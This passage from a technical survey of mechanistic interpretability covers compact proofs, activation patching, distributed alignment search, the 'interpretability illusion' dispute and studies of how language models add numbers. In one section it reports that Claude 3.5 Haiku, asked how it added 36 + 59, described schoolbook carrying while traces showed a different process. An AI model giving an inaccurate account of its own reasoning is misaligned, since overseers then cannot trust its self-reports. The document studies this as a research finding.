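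Stander and colleagues also predicted that only whether a unit's input is 0 should matter, not its sign. When they replaced ReLU, which discards negative inputs, with the absolute value, 128 networks kept 100% accuracy and their error fell. This result does not follow from the matrix account. They still cautioned that it is very hard to be confident about an interpretation, even in such a simple setting.

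### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

Testing a network on every input proves its accuracy, but the proof quickly gets longer as the number of possible inputs grows. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether understanding a network's mechanism can shorten the proof. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs.

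The networks attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy the number they attend to. A proof can use this to avoid checking every sequence. For example, the order of the numbers hardly matters, and checking sequences with at most three distinct numbers is enough to draw conclusions about the rest. The proof has to use the worst case for any part of the network that the explanation leaves out.

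| Method | Arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Use part of the mechanism | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The second method needs about four million times fewer operations than the first but proves a slightly weaker result. The third needs even fewer, but small errors from its worst-case assumptions add up and weaken the guarantee considerably. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of errors as the main obstacle for larger networks.

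Proofs of this kind also limit how often two networks disagree. If each is right on at least 95.31% of all inputs, they can give different answers on at most 2 × 4.69% = 9.38% of them. This bound holds with certainty, unlike one from a random sample, but it applies only to the distribution in the proof, in which every sequence is equally likely.

A compact proof can also test an explanation of a network. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the method measures an explanation's accuracy by how close the proven bound is to the true value, and its simplicity by how short the proof is. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the proof checks how far the real network departs from the explanation.

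Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied this test to the permutation networks by trying to turn the coset account into a proof of their accuracy. The resulting lower bound on accuracy was 0% for every network. They also argue that Chughtai and colleagues did not explain the crucial step, how ReLU units multiply matrices.

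Their own account combines the two. The matrices also shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves. For permutations of four items, these vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and each permutation moves corners to corners. The network has a unit for each ordered pair of these vectors, so a set of five gives 25 units. Wu and colleagues proved that a unit's weights have this structure exactly when they fit both earlier descriptions, so Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had each described part of it.

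In an idealised network of this kind, the score for an answer depends only on how that answer differs from the right one, not on which two permutations went in, so checking one input is enough to check all 14,400. The same is true of an idealised Clock network, but not of an idealised Pizza network, whose scores also depend on a − b. With modulus 59, one would have to check 30 pairs for the Pizza network, one for each size of difference. The choice of algorithm therefore affects the length of a proof, even though it does not change the labels.

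After checking the idealised network, the proof compares it with the real one. If the idealised network's lead for the right answer is larger than the greatest possible difference between the two networks' logits, the real network must also be right on that input. Wu and colleagues did this for 100 networks. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half, although all the networks were almost perfectly accurate. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many lacked part of the proposed structure, for example because units for some pairs of vectors were missing. The networks had evidently learned somewhat different mechanisms, even though their labels were nearly identical on the whole domain.

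A tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation. Failing to prove one is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the researchers may have made their worst-case assumptions too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues say that this may have happened with the coset account. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account cannot be right, and the results again seemed to support it. They argue that such interventions can refute an explanation, but that passing them is weaker evidence that it is correct.

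## Causal experiments that test which algorithm a network runs

The interventions on the permutation networks tested a few hand-picked predictions. Causal abstraction is a general framework for such tests. It describes an algorithm as a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from earlier variables. A mapping pairs each variable with a part of the network and translates that part's state into a value of the variable.

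Suppose we change a part of the network and then read off the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if we always get the same result by reading off the variables first and then making the matching change in the algorithm. Chalmers's account of implementation has a similar requirement, since its rules must also hold for combinations of values that never occur in a normal run.

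### Swapping the state of one hidden unit

Researchers usually make the change with an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. They run the network on one input, the source, and record the state of the chosen part. They then run it on another input, the base, but set that part to the recorded state. Finally, they make the same swap in the algorithm and compare its output with the network's.

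In the |a − b| network for XOR, one hidden unit computes "a AND NOT b" (only a) and the other computes "b AND NOT a" (only b). Suppose the base input is (0, 1), the source input is (1, 0), and the swap replaces the "only a" unit's value on the base with its value on the source.

| | Base run | Source run | Base run with the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only a" unit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Only b" unit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
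| Network's output | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Algorithm's output | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the algorithm, both intermediate values are now true, so OR gives 1. The network gives 2, which matches if any output above 0.5 counts as 1.

Interchange accuracy is the share of base-source pairs on which the outputs agree. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines it over all ordered pairs, so XOR has 16 pairs. With the 0.5 threshold, the |a − b| network agrees with its algorithm on all 16. If the numbers must match exactly, it agrees on 15 and fails on the pair in the table.

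The test can also reject an algorithm. In the textbook XOR network, ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1), if either hidden unit is taken to stand for "only a", the network and the algorithm agree on just 10 of the 16 pairs. If the units stand for "a OR b" and "a AND b", they agree on all 16. They also agree on all 16 if the first unit instead stands for the number of 1s, even when the outputs must match exactly. The test therefore rules out "only a" here but does not distinguish "a OR b" from counting.

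The swap in the table sets both hidden units to 1, a state that no input produces. The four XOR inputs produce three hidden-layer states in the textbook network, and swapping one unit at a time adds three more. An interchange test therefore has two domains: the inputs for the base and source runs, and the internal states that swapping can create.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls interventions "input-restricted" if every swapped value comes from running the network on some input, possibly with other such swaps in place. The domain of internal states these interventions produce is smaller than the one Chalmers required, which contained every combination of values, but larger than the set that ordinary inputs produce. Researchers disagree about whether the network's behaviour on the extra states is evidence of how it handles ordinary inputs.

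### How many explanations fit one XOR network

An interchange test checks a proposed algorithm, so other algorithms might pass too. Méloux and colleagues trained a network small enough to try a huge number of explanations on. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, and it computed XOR perfectly.

They searched for explanations in two ways. In the first, they listed the network's circuits, deleted everything outside each one, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR without error. They then tried to label every unit in each circuit with a logic gate, splitting the unit's range of activity into a part that counts as 0 and a part that counts as 1. A labelling was valid if applying the gates to the 0s and 1s gave the same values as running the network and then converting its activity to 0s and 1s. Each circuit had 535.8 valid labellings on average, about 45,500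 in total.

In the second search, they started from two formulas for XOR and looked for mappings from the formulas' intermediate values to the network's units that gave perfect interchange accuracy. They found 159 such mappings after removing redundant ones, with at least one for each formula. So neither the algorithm nor its location in the network was unique.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit labellings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit labelling.

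Training one network on several tasks had the opposite effect. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once from the same two inputs, the number of explanations per gate fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, then levelled off. Language models are much larger than these networks but also do far more tasks, so it is hard to predict which effect would be larger. Size alone does not seem to remove the problem, since Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

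Networks that saw the four XOR inputs in unequal proportions during training tended to have more perfect circuits, but the number of interchange mappings didn't change significantly. Adding noise to the inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of labellings from 107,000 to 285,000.

These counts leave out many possible explanations. The larger experiments covered only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network. The circuit search assigned each gate to a single unit, although a network may spread a value over several units. Every variable also had only two values, which excludes the counting description of the textbook network.

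The counts also treat some explanations as different when they hardly differ. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 labellings. If we work out the value each labelling gives every unit on the four XOR inputs, the labellings fall into six groups of four, with identical values within each group. For example, one labelling has a unit compute "p OR q" and another has it copy p, where p means "the inputs are not both true" and q means "neither input is true". The two rules disagree only if q is true and p is false, which no input can produce.

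Some of the other differences depend on where one divides a unit's range of activity into 0 and 1. One unit in this circuit has three levels of activity. It computes "not both" if the middle level counts as 1 and "neither" if it counts as 0. Shagrir's three-level gate has the same ambiguity.

The interchange test was much more selective in the same network. Of 56 formulas for XOR, only four had a perfect mapping. All four combine "both" with "at least one", or the opposites of these, and none uses "only a" or "only b". Two of the four differ only in whether they record each intermediate value or its opposite, and the other two add a redundant step. The test therefore identified the general method, but not the exact formula or which units computed each step, since either of two units could stand for "at least one".

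Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would solve the problem of competing explanations, because a rival may need only one more unit than the simplest. They also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and physicists use both. Any explanation that works is likewise enough for predicting or controlling a network, but deciding whether two networks run the same algorithm requires a rule for which differences count.

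### Mappings that can match any algorithm

Networks often spread a value over many units. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, accounts for this by applying an invertible function to a layer's state, swapping some coordinates of the result, and then applying the inverse to return to an ordinary state. The function is normally a rotation, so each of the algorithm's variables occupies certain directions in the layer. Training adjusts the rotation so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible.

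Causal abstraction does not require the function to be a rotation. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any invertible function is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an input-restricted abstraction of every network that solves it, given four further conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
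- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

These conditions are realistic for many networks. Sutter and colleagues show that randomly initialised transformers almost surely satisfy the second, if one ignores rounding.

Roughly, the result holds because a state that belongs to only one input identifies that input. The function can therefore look up the input, compute the value of the algorithm's variable, and write it into the coordinates that the experimenter will swap. After the swap, the inverse function can send the new combination to a state that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct, because the function carries out the algorithm.

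This argument therefore resembles Putnam's argument about automata with inputs and outputs. It is even closer to Chalmers's machine with an input memory, because a state that differs for every input records the input. Chalmers ruled that machine out by requiring a separate physical region for each variable. An invertible function on a whole layer avoids his requirement, since it can mix all the units before dividing the result into variables.

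Sutter and colleagues also trained such functions. One task was to decide whether x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ are both true or both false. With rotations, interchange accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which seems to show where the network stores the two comparisons. With a flexible non-linear function, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even in networks with random weights.

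They then tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. It could be aligned even with the 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learned the task. At every model size, the alignment was perfect when the weights were random, so a perfect alignment does not show that a model learned the algorithm in training.

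One response is to require mappings to be linear, or at least simple, and some evidence supports this. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the accuracy of a linear mapping rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while an eight-layer non-linear mapping was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear mappings, but they can't turn the intuition into an argument. Linear mappings sometimes had higher interchange accuracy than the network's own accuracy on the task, so they too may do part of the computation. Some evidence also suggests that networks store some values non-linearly, and a linear test would miss those.

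Requiring simple mappings does not make the explanation unique either. The mappings in Méloux and colleagues' XOR networks used no learned function and were about as simple as possible, yet several algorithms passed the causal test. Whether a mapping is simple also depends on the coordinates one starts from, much as Lewis's appeal to natural functions depends on what counts as natural.

Researchers could also require a mapping to work on inputs unlike those used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its interchange accuracy was low. The perfect scores came from new sentences that used the training names. If a claim is about names in general, a mapping that works on new names is better evidence than one that doesn't. This requirement again involves choosing a domain, but it is easier to justify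 than a limit on complexity because users of the claim can say which inputs they care about.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Linear mappings can also give misleading results by putting a network into states that its inputs never produce. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that returns its input x unchanged. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and its output is

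0 × (unit 1) + 2 × (unit 2) + 1 × (unit 3).

Unit 1 has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Unit 3 carries the signal. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, a swap that makes the network behave as if its input were 5 should give an output of 5.

| What the experimenter swaps | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
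| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction "unit 1 + unit 2" | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The direction "unit 1 − unit 2" | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

Swapping along the direction "unit 1 + unit 2" works perfectly, although neither unit affects the output in a normal run. The source and base differ along this direction because of unit 1, and the swap moves part of that difference into unit 2, where it affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because an experimenter would conclude that the direction carries x when the intervention has activated a pathway that the network does not use.

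They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. At one layer, they swapped information about the order of the two names. They then measured how often the model switched to the wrong name and how far its preference for the right name fell, on a scale where 100% means no preference on average.

| What the experimenters swapped | Fall in preference | Answers switched |
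|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state of a feedforward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| One learned direction in that block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole state of the main stream between layers | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One learned direction in the main stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping the block's whole state did nothing useful, but swapping one learned direction within it removed nearly half of the preference. Most of this effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output. They concluded that the direction in the block was illusory and the one in the main stream was genuine, and supported the second conclusion with other experiments on the model's components.

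In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that studied the permutation networks, reject the word "illusion". They applied the removal test to unit 3 of the toy network, the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine. Keeping only the part that can affect the output gave 1.8 instead of 5, so this direction failed too.

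That figure depends on the length of the remaining part. Wu and colleagues kept its original length, which is less than 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as swapping along a direction normally requires, gives an output of 5 for both unit 3 and "unit 1 + unit 2". Either way, the test does not separate the two directions in this network. The hidden state doesn't separate them either, since no input produces (1, 0, 5) or (3, 2, 1).

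Both sides agree that the labels in the toy network are partly a matter of choice. The network can be read as copying x once through unit 3, or as computing x − x + x, where "unit 1 + unit 2" and "unit 1 − unit 2" are two contributions that cancel. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the hidden layer puts the supposedly illusory direction in the place of unit 3. They argue that a real model has natural boundaries, because attention heads and feedforward blocks do different jobs, and that rotations across these boundaries would give worse explanations.

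Wu and colleagues regard the 4.2% switching rate in GPT-2 as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of such sentences right and their own studies have reached rates of around 85%. But Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components often share a signal, so one that shifts nearly half the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

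Makelov and colleagues' strongest argument doesn't depend on either measure. They still found such directions after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the directions exist because of the geometry of the surrounding layers. They expect to find such directions in every feedforward block between two communicating parts of a model, and think it unlikely that all these blocks take part in the task. But they admit that they call some explanations illusory without having a definition of the true one.

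Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that when a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up to approximately the effect of swapping the whole state. In the toy network the sum is exact. Swapping "unit 1 + unit 2" changes the output by +4, "unit 1 − unit 2" by −4 and unit 3 by +4, and swapping the whole state changes it by +4. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the other parts is in the opposite direction.

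Swapping a learned direction often moves a network's answer further than changing the whole input does. In one small language model judging film reviews, swapping the last state before the output moved the answer exactly as far as changing the whole input, as it must. Swapping one direction that DAS had learned from that state moved the answer three times as far. In six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. The usual training objective for DAS rewards a larger effect, so it favours directions that leave out the parts of the state that oppose the change. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the objective to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared.

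Inside the models, DAS with the usual objective also had an effect at places where swapping the whole state had no significant effect. The GPT-2 block is an example. The supposedly genuine direction in the main stream is not, because swapping the whole state there also had a large effect (123.6%), though the learned direction had a larger one (140.7%). Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that a larger effect alone is not stronger evidence that a direction carries the variable. They recommend whole-state swapping as a reference because it involves no training.

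Changing the direction in the block gives some control over GPT-2's answers, regardless of how the model normally uses that direction. But the change creates a state that no sentence produces, so its effect is weak evidence about the steps GPT-2 takes on ordinary sentences, unless swapping the whole state has a similar effect.

### Comparing two networks without naming their algorithm

Sun and Toneva compare networks without proposing an algorithm. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare networks A and B, they make variants of A by disturbing components that don't matter for the task, which should leave its interpretation unchanged. They then test whether A's internal states are closer to those of its variants or to those of B. Two sets of states are close if a linear function can predict each from the other with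 little error.

Repeating the comparison from B's side and with many variants gives a score called congruity. It is 1 if a network's own variant is closer only half the time, as expected if the two networks were interchangeable, and 0 if the variant is always closer.

They first tested the score on their 600 networks that check whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10. They knew which procedure each network used. The four sorting procedures differ in how they check the sorted list. One checks that even and odd numbers alternate, which works because a sorted list of ten numbers from 1 to 10 can alternate only if it rises by one each time. Another sorts the list in descending order, adds each number's position to the number and checks that the totals are equal. One of the two counting procedures replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then looks for repeats.

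Networks built from the same procedure had high congruity, even though they ranged from two to six layers. The sorting procedures had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another but 0.01 with the counting procedures. The score therefore separated the individual procedures and also grouped them into families by the information they use, as Peacocke's "level 1.5" would.

Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier work had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. Average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If the result is reliable, researchers could study the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and apply their findings to the one with 2.8 billion.

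This evidence is weaker than that from the list-checking networks because nobody built the language models to follow a known procedure. Models in one family also share training data and design, which could make their internal states similar for reasons unrelated to the task. Sun and Toneva could not explain why two Pythia models were closer to GPT-2 models than the other Pythia models were. They also needed the earlier circuits to decide which components they could disturb, so the method still depends on some analysis of each network.

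Congruity can also compare different tasks. Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 predicting the next word with GPT-2 naming a word's part of speech. The score was 0.48 over all next words and significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation. Since unrelated next-word predictions score about a half, the meaning of a score depends on the comparison, and 0.43 between sorting procedures doesn't mean they are 43% the same.

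The method always compares interpretations at a chosen level of abstraction, which the choice of disturbances sets. Sun and Toneva proved that some choice is unavoidable. Suppose two language models give the same outputs on a task, and one may pick any level at which to call their algorithms the same. Then the algorithms are always the same, for three reasons:

- Both models have a description with a single step, from input to output, and on this task the two descriptions are identical.
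- One can build a third model that runs both side by side and averages their outputs. Each original is then an abstraction of the third model.
- If each model has at least one unused internal variable, a one-to-one translation exists between all their internal states, and it respects interventions.

The translation is possible because a single real number can encode a whole list of numbers. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 gives 0.1324, and both numbers can be recovered from it. An unused variable can therefore hold everything in the other model, much as the idle machine's tape held every state of the primality tester. Unless the level of description is fixed, running the same algorithm means only giving the same outputs on the task. For instance, the two XOR networks run the same algorithm if the description has a single step, but different algorithms if it has one two-valued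 variable for each hidden unit.

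## Studies of how language models add numbers

Marr explained his three levels with a cash register that adds. Since 2024, researchers have looked inside language models to find out how they add and have proposed several algorithms. The studies also use different models, numbers and prompt wording, so two accounts may differ for any of these reasons or because they describe addition at different levels.

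### Three accounts of adding short numbers

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four open language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. The prompts had the form "36 + 59 =", with both numbers between 0 and 300. In these models, each of the two numbers is a single token and so is their sum, so the answer contains no written intermediate steps.

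"Arithmetic Without Algorithms: Language Models Solve Math With a Bag of Heuristics" swapped internal states between prompts, as in an interchange intervention, to find the parts of a model that matter for arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, six attention heads were enough for addition. Three of them copy the two numbers and the plus sign to the end of the prompt, where feedforward layers work out the answer. Only about 200 neurons in each of these layers, roughly 1.5%, had much effect on the answer, and most respond to a simple pattern. One responds when the sum is between 240 and 270, and raises the scores of answers such as 254 and 255. Another responds when one of the numbers leaves remainder 2 on division by 5.

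Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into types like these. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fit the pattern, and by less on other prompts. The types are approximate, because a neuron counted as a match if its strongest prompts had at least a 60% overlap with a pattern.

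Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and found that nine quantities describe each model's internal state for a number a quite well:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first quantity gives a position on a line, and the others give positions on circles like those in the modular addition networks. Numbers with the same last digit share a point on the circle with T = 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a helix, because moving along a line while going round a circle traces one. To test it, they replaced GPT-J's state for a number with the nine-quantity version and measured how far the right answer's score recovered. The score rose by 7.21 with the nine quantities, 8.34 with the full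 original state and 6.13 with a general-purpose summary of the same size as the nine-quantity version.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the models represent numbers as helices and add by rotating them, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the helices for a and b to the end of the prompt, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. The evidence for the first and last stages is better than for the rotation itself, which the researchers could not isolate. The Pizza algorithm also starts with numbers represented on circles, so finding circles does not establish that a model uses the Clock algorithm.

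A model may add using circles rather than a line because neighbouring numbers are far apart on the smaller circles, so small errors of position matter less. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's states for 0 to 99 and used it to add. The fit was very close (R² = 0.997), but adding with the line gave the right answer to fewer than 20% of sums below 100, whereas GPT-J got more than 80% right.

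The third account concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how it answers 36 + 59. They used attribution graphs, which map how the parts of a more readable substitute model influence its output, and recorded how those parts respond to all pairs from 0 to 99. Two paths ran in parallel:

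- One estimated the size of the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92".
- The other found the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table entry: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The trace for its original answer showed the two parallel paths instead. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to imitate written explanations separately from learning to add. Pylyshyn noted a similar problem with people's reports of their own thinking. Tracing also has limits, since the substitute model is imperfect and the method gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers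 tried.

### One process or several

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp, but the division is less sharp at a coarse level of description. In all three accounts, the model computes several partial facts about the sum, such as its last digit and approximate size, and answers with the number that fits them all. McCracken and colleagues' template for modular addition has the same form. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be detecting one point on Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle with T = 10.

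*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that a list of specialised neurons and a set of circles describe the same process in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. The paper examines sums of numbers from 1 to 100 and questions such as "what month is six months after August?". It identifies 28 neurons in that layer that do the adding in both kinds of task. These neurons fall into clusters, and each cluster handles the circle for one period.

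Two finer differences remain. The first is whether the model represents the sum before it chooses an answer. Feucht and colleagues found that it does, although neurons that each raise the scores of suitable answers would not need this stage. When they moved the internal state for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the month that 14 wraps round to. Conversely, the state for "six months after August" made the model answer 14 to an unrelated sum. Swaps along learned directions can exaggerate an effect, but they learned the directions for each task separately, so the training did not reward swaps between tasks.

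The second difference is how the model finds the last digit. A table of digit pairs and a rotation give the same digit by different steps. Both accounts could be right, though, because the evidence for the table comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku and the evidence for rotation comes mainly from GPT-J.

No two of these studies tested the same model on exactly the same prompts. Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark come close, since both used GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but their results show how much the remaining differences matter:

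| Model | Nikankin and colleagues: numbers 0–300, sum only | Kantamneni and Tegmark: numbers 0–99, with an added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 23% | 80.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 77.2% |
| Llama 8B | 97% (version 3) | 98.0% (version 3.1) |

The range and the wording both changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed, though Kantamneni and Tegmark found that added instructions helped significantly. Both groups ran their swapping experiments only on prompts that GPT-J answered correctly. Their accounts therefore describe how GPT-J produces right answers on two different sets of inputs, one of which contains less than a quarter of the prompts it was drawn from.

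Like Kantamneni and Tegmark, Feucht and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B, and the two studies' input ranges share 9,801 pairs. The prompts again differ, and Kantamneni and Tegmark did their detailed analysis on GPT-J. They found weaker evidence that Llama represents the sum as a helix, and suspected that Llama uses a modified algorithm.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) applies Nikankin and colleagues' classification to Llama-3-8B and two smaller models, with sums written as symbols, words and computer code. The neurons' types were mostly the same across the three forms, which suggests that the heuristics don't depend on one notation. A more decisive test would apply both methods to one model and one set of prompts, for example by switching off the heuristic neurons and checking whether the helix for the sum disappears.

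### Longer numbers

With longer numbers, a model has to write the sum over several tokens, starting from the left. Carries in schoolbook addition pass from right to left, so the model must account for carries from columns it has not yet written.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B, which reads and writes one digit per token, adds three 10-digit numbers. They describe the carry into a column by its "carry potential", the total value of the columns to its right divided by the column's own place value. If the next two columns add up to 14 and 11, for example, the potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. Columns that add up to 9, 9 and 9 give 0.999 and no carry, while 9, 9 and 10 give exactly 1 and a carry.

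Errors were most common when the carry potential was close to a whole number. The pattern roughly matched a model in which Qwen3-4B estimates the potential with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.05 (R² = 0.80). The estimated standard deviation rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five.

Wen and colleagues also trained small classifiers to read the column total and the carry from the model's internal state. A correction based on these readings raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. With the true carry and the model's column total, the share was 96.0%. With the true column total and the model's carry, it was 90.5%. The model's internal column totals therefore seem mostly right, and the carries seem to be the main weakness.

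*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately larger models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, add numbers of different lengths. Each model was given 100 sums of two random numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Without a tool, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

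Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. For 555,555 + 123,456, shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. The other, which Bie and colleagues call a close carry, is a wrong carry where a column adds up to 9 or 10.

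For some models, close-carry errors looked like independent accidents. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, it gets a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About a fifth of columns are close carries, so even a small p matters for long numbers:

| Digits | Close carries | Accuracy if p = 1% | Accuracy if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 96% | 81% |
| 50 | 10 | 90% | 60% |
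| 100 | 20 | 82% | 36% |

These are calculated values that leave out misalignment. Measured accuracy did not always fall smoothly. GPT-5 did better on numbers whose length was a multiple of three, probably because its tokens hold up to three digits and other lengths leave a shorter token at the end.

### One-step answers, written working and tools

A language model can give different outputs for the same sum depending on whether it answers immediately, is allowed to reason first, or has a calculator, so these are three different systems even though they share the same weights. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) measured addition accuracy under different reasoning settings, counting an answer as right if its first 15 significant digits were correct.

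| Model | Minimal or no reasoning | Maximal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 91.0% |

If both settings were tested on the same sums, GPT-5 with maximal reasoning and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning must have given different answers to at least 21.8% of them. The studies of models' internals on short sums cover only immediate answers, so their findings may not apply to a model that reasons first. It is less clear whether Bie and colleagues' results concern immediate answers, because some of their models can reason before replying even when the reply contains only the answer.

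Having a model write out its working can also change the algorithm it uses. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fits a formula for how accuracy falls as problems get longer. The formula failed for a Gemini Pro model on ordinary addition, but worked once the prompt made the model split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed procedure. The paper suggests that the model may otherwise use different algorithms for problems of different lengths.

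A model can still depend on familiar notation when it writes out its working. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested addition with written working in three versions of a model, saved after different stages of further training. All three scored at least 97.7% on two-digit numbers and lower on four- and six-digit numbers. Putting a vertical bar between the digits cut one version's accuracy from 85.9% to 56.3%, although the prompt explained the bars. Writing the answer from right to left cut another version's accuracy from 81.6% to 22.7%, although this order should make carrying easier.

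### What licenses the word "addition"

A model that always picks its highest-scoring token gives one fixed output for each prompt, so a single wrong sum shows that the function it computes is not exactly addition. People who still say that such a model adds may mean that it adds with errors, that it adds only over a limited range, or that it computes some other function that matches addition on familiar cases, as quus does. These descriptions can fit the same answers, but they lead to different predictions about further tests.

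| Description | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| Addition with errors | Wrong answers vary when the model tries again, and its internal states often hold the right sum |
| Addition over a range | Answers are almost always right up to a boundary that one can state in advance, and break down beyond it |
| A different function | The same wrong answers recur, and one rule predicts them for new numbers |

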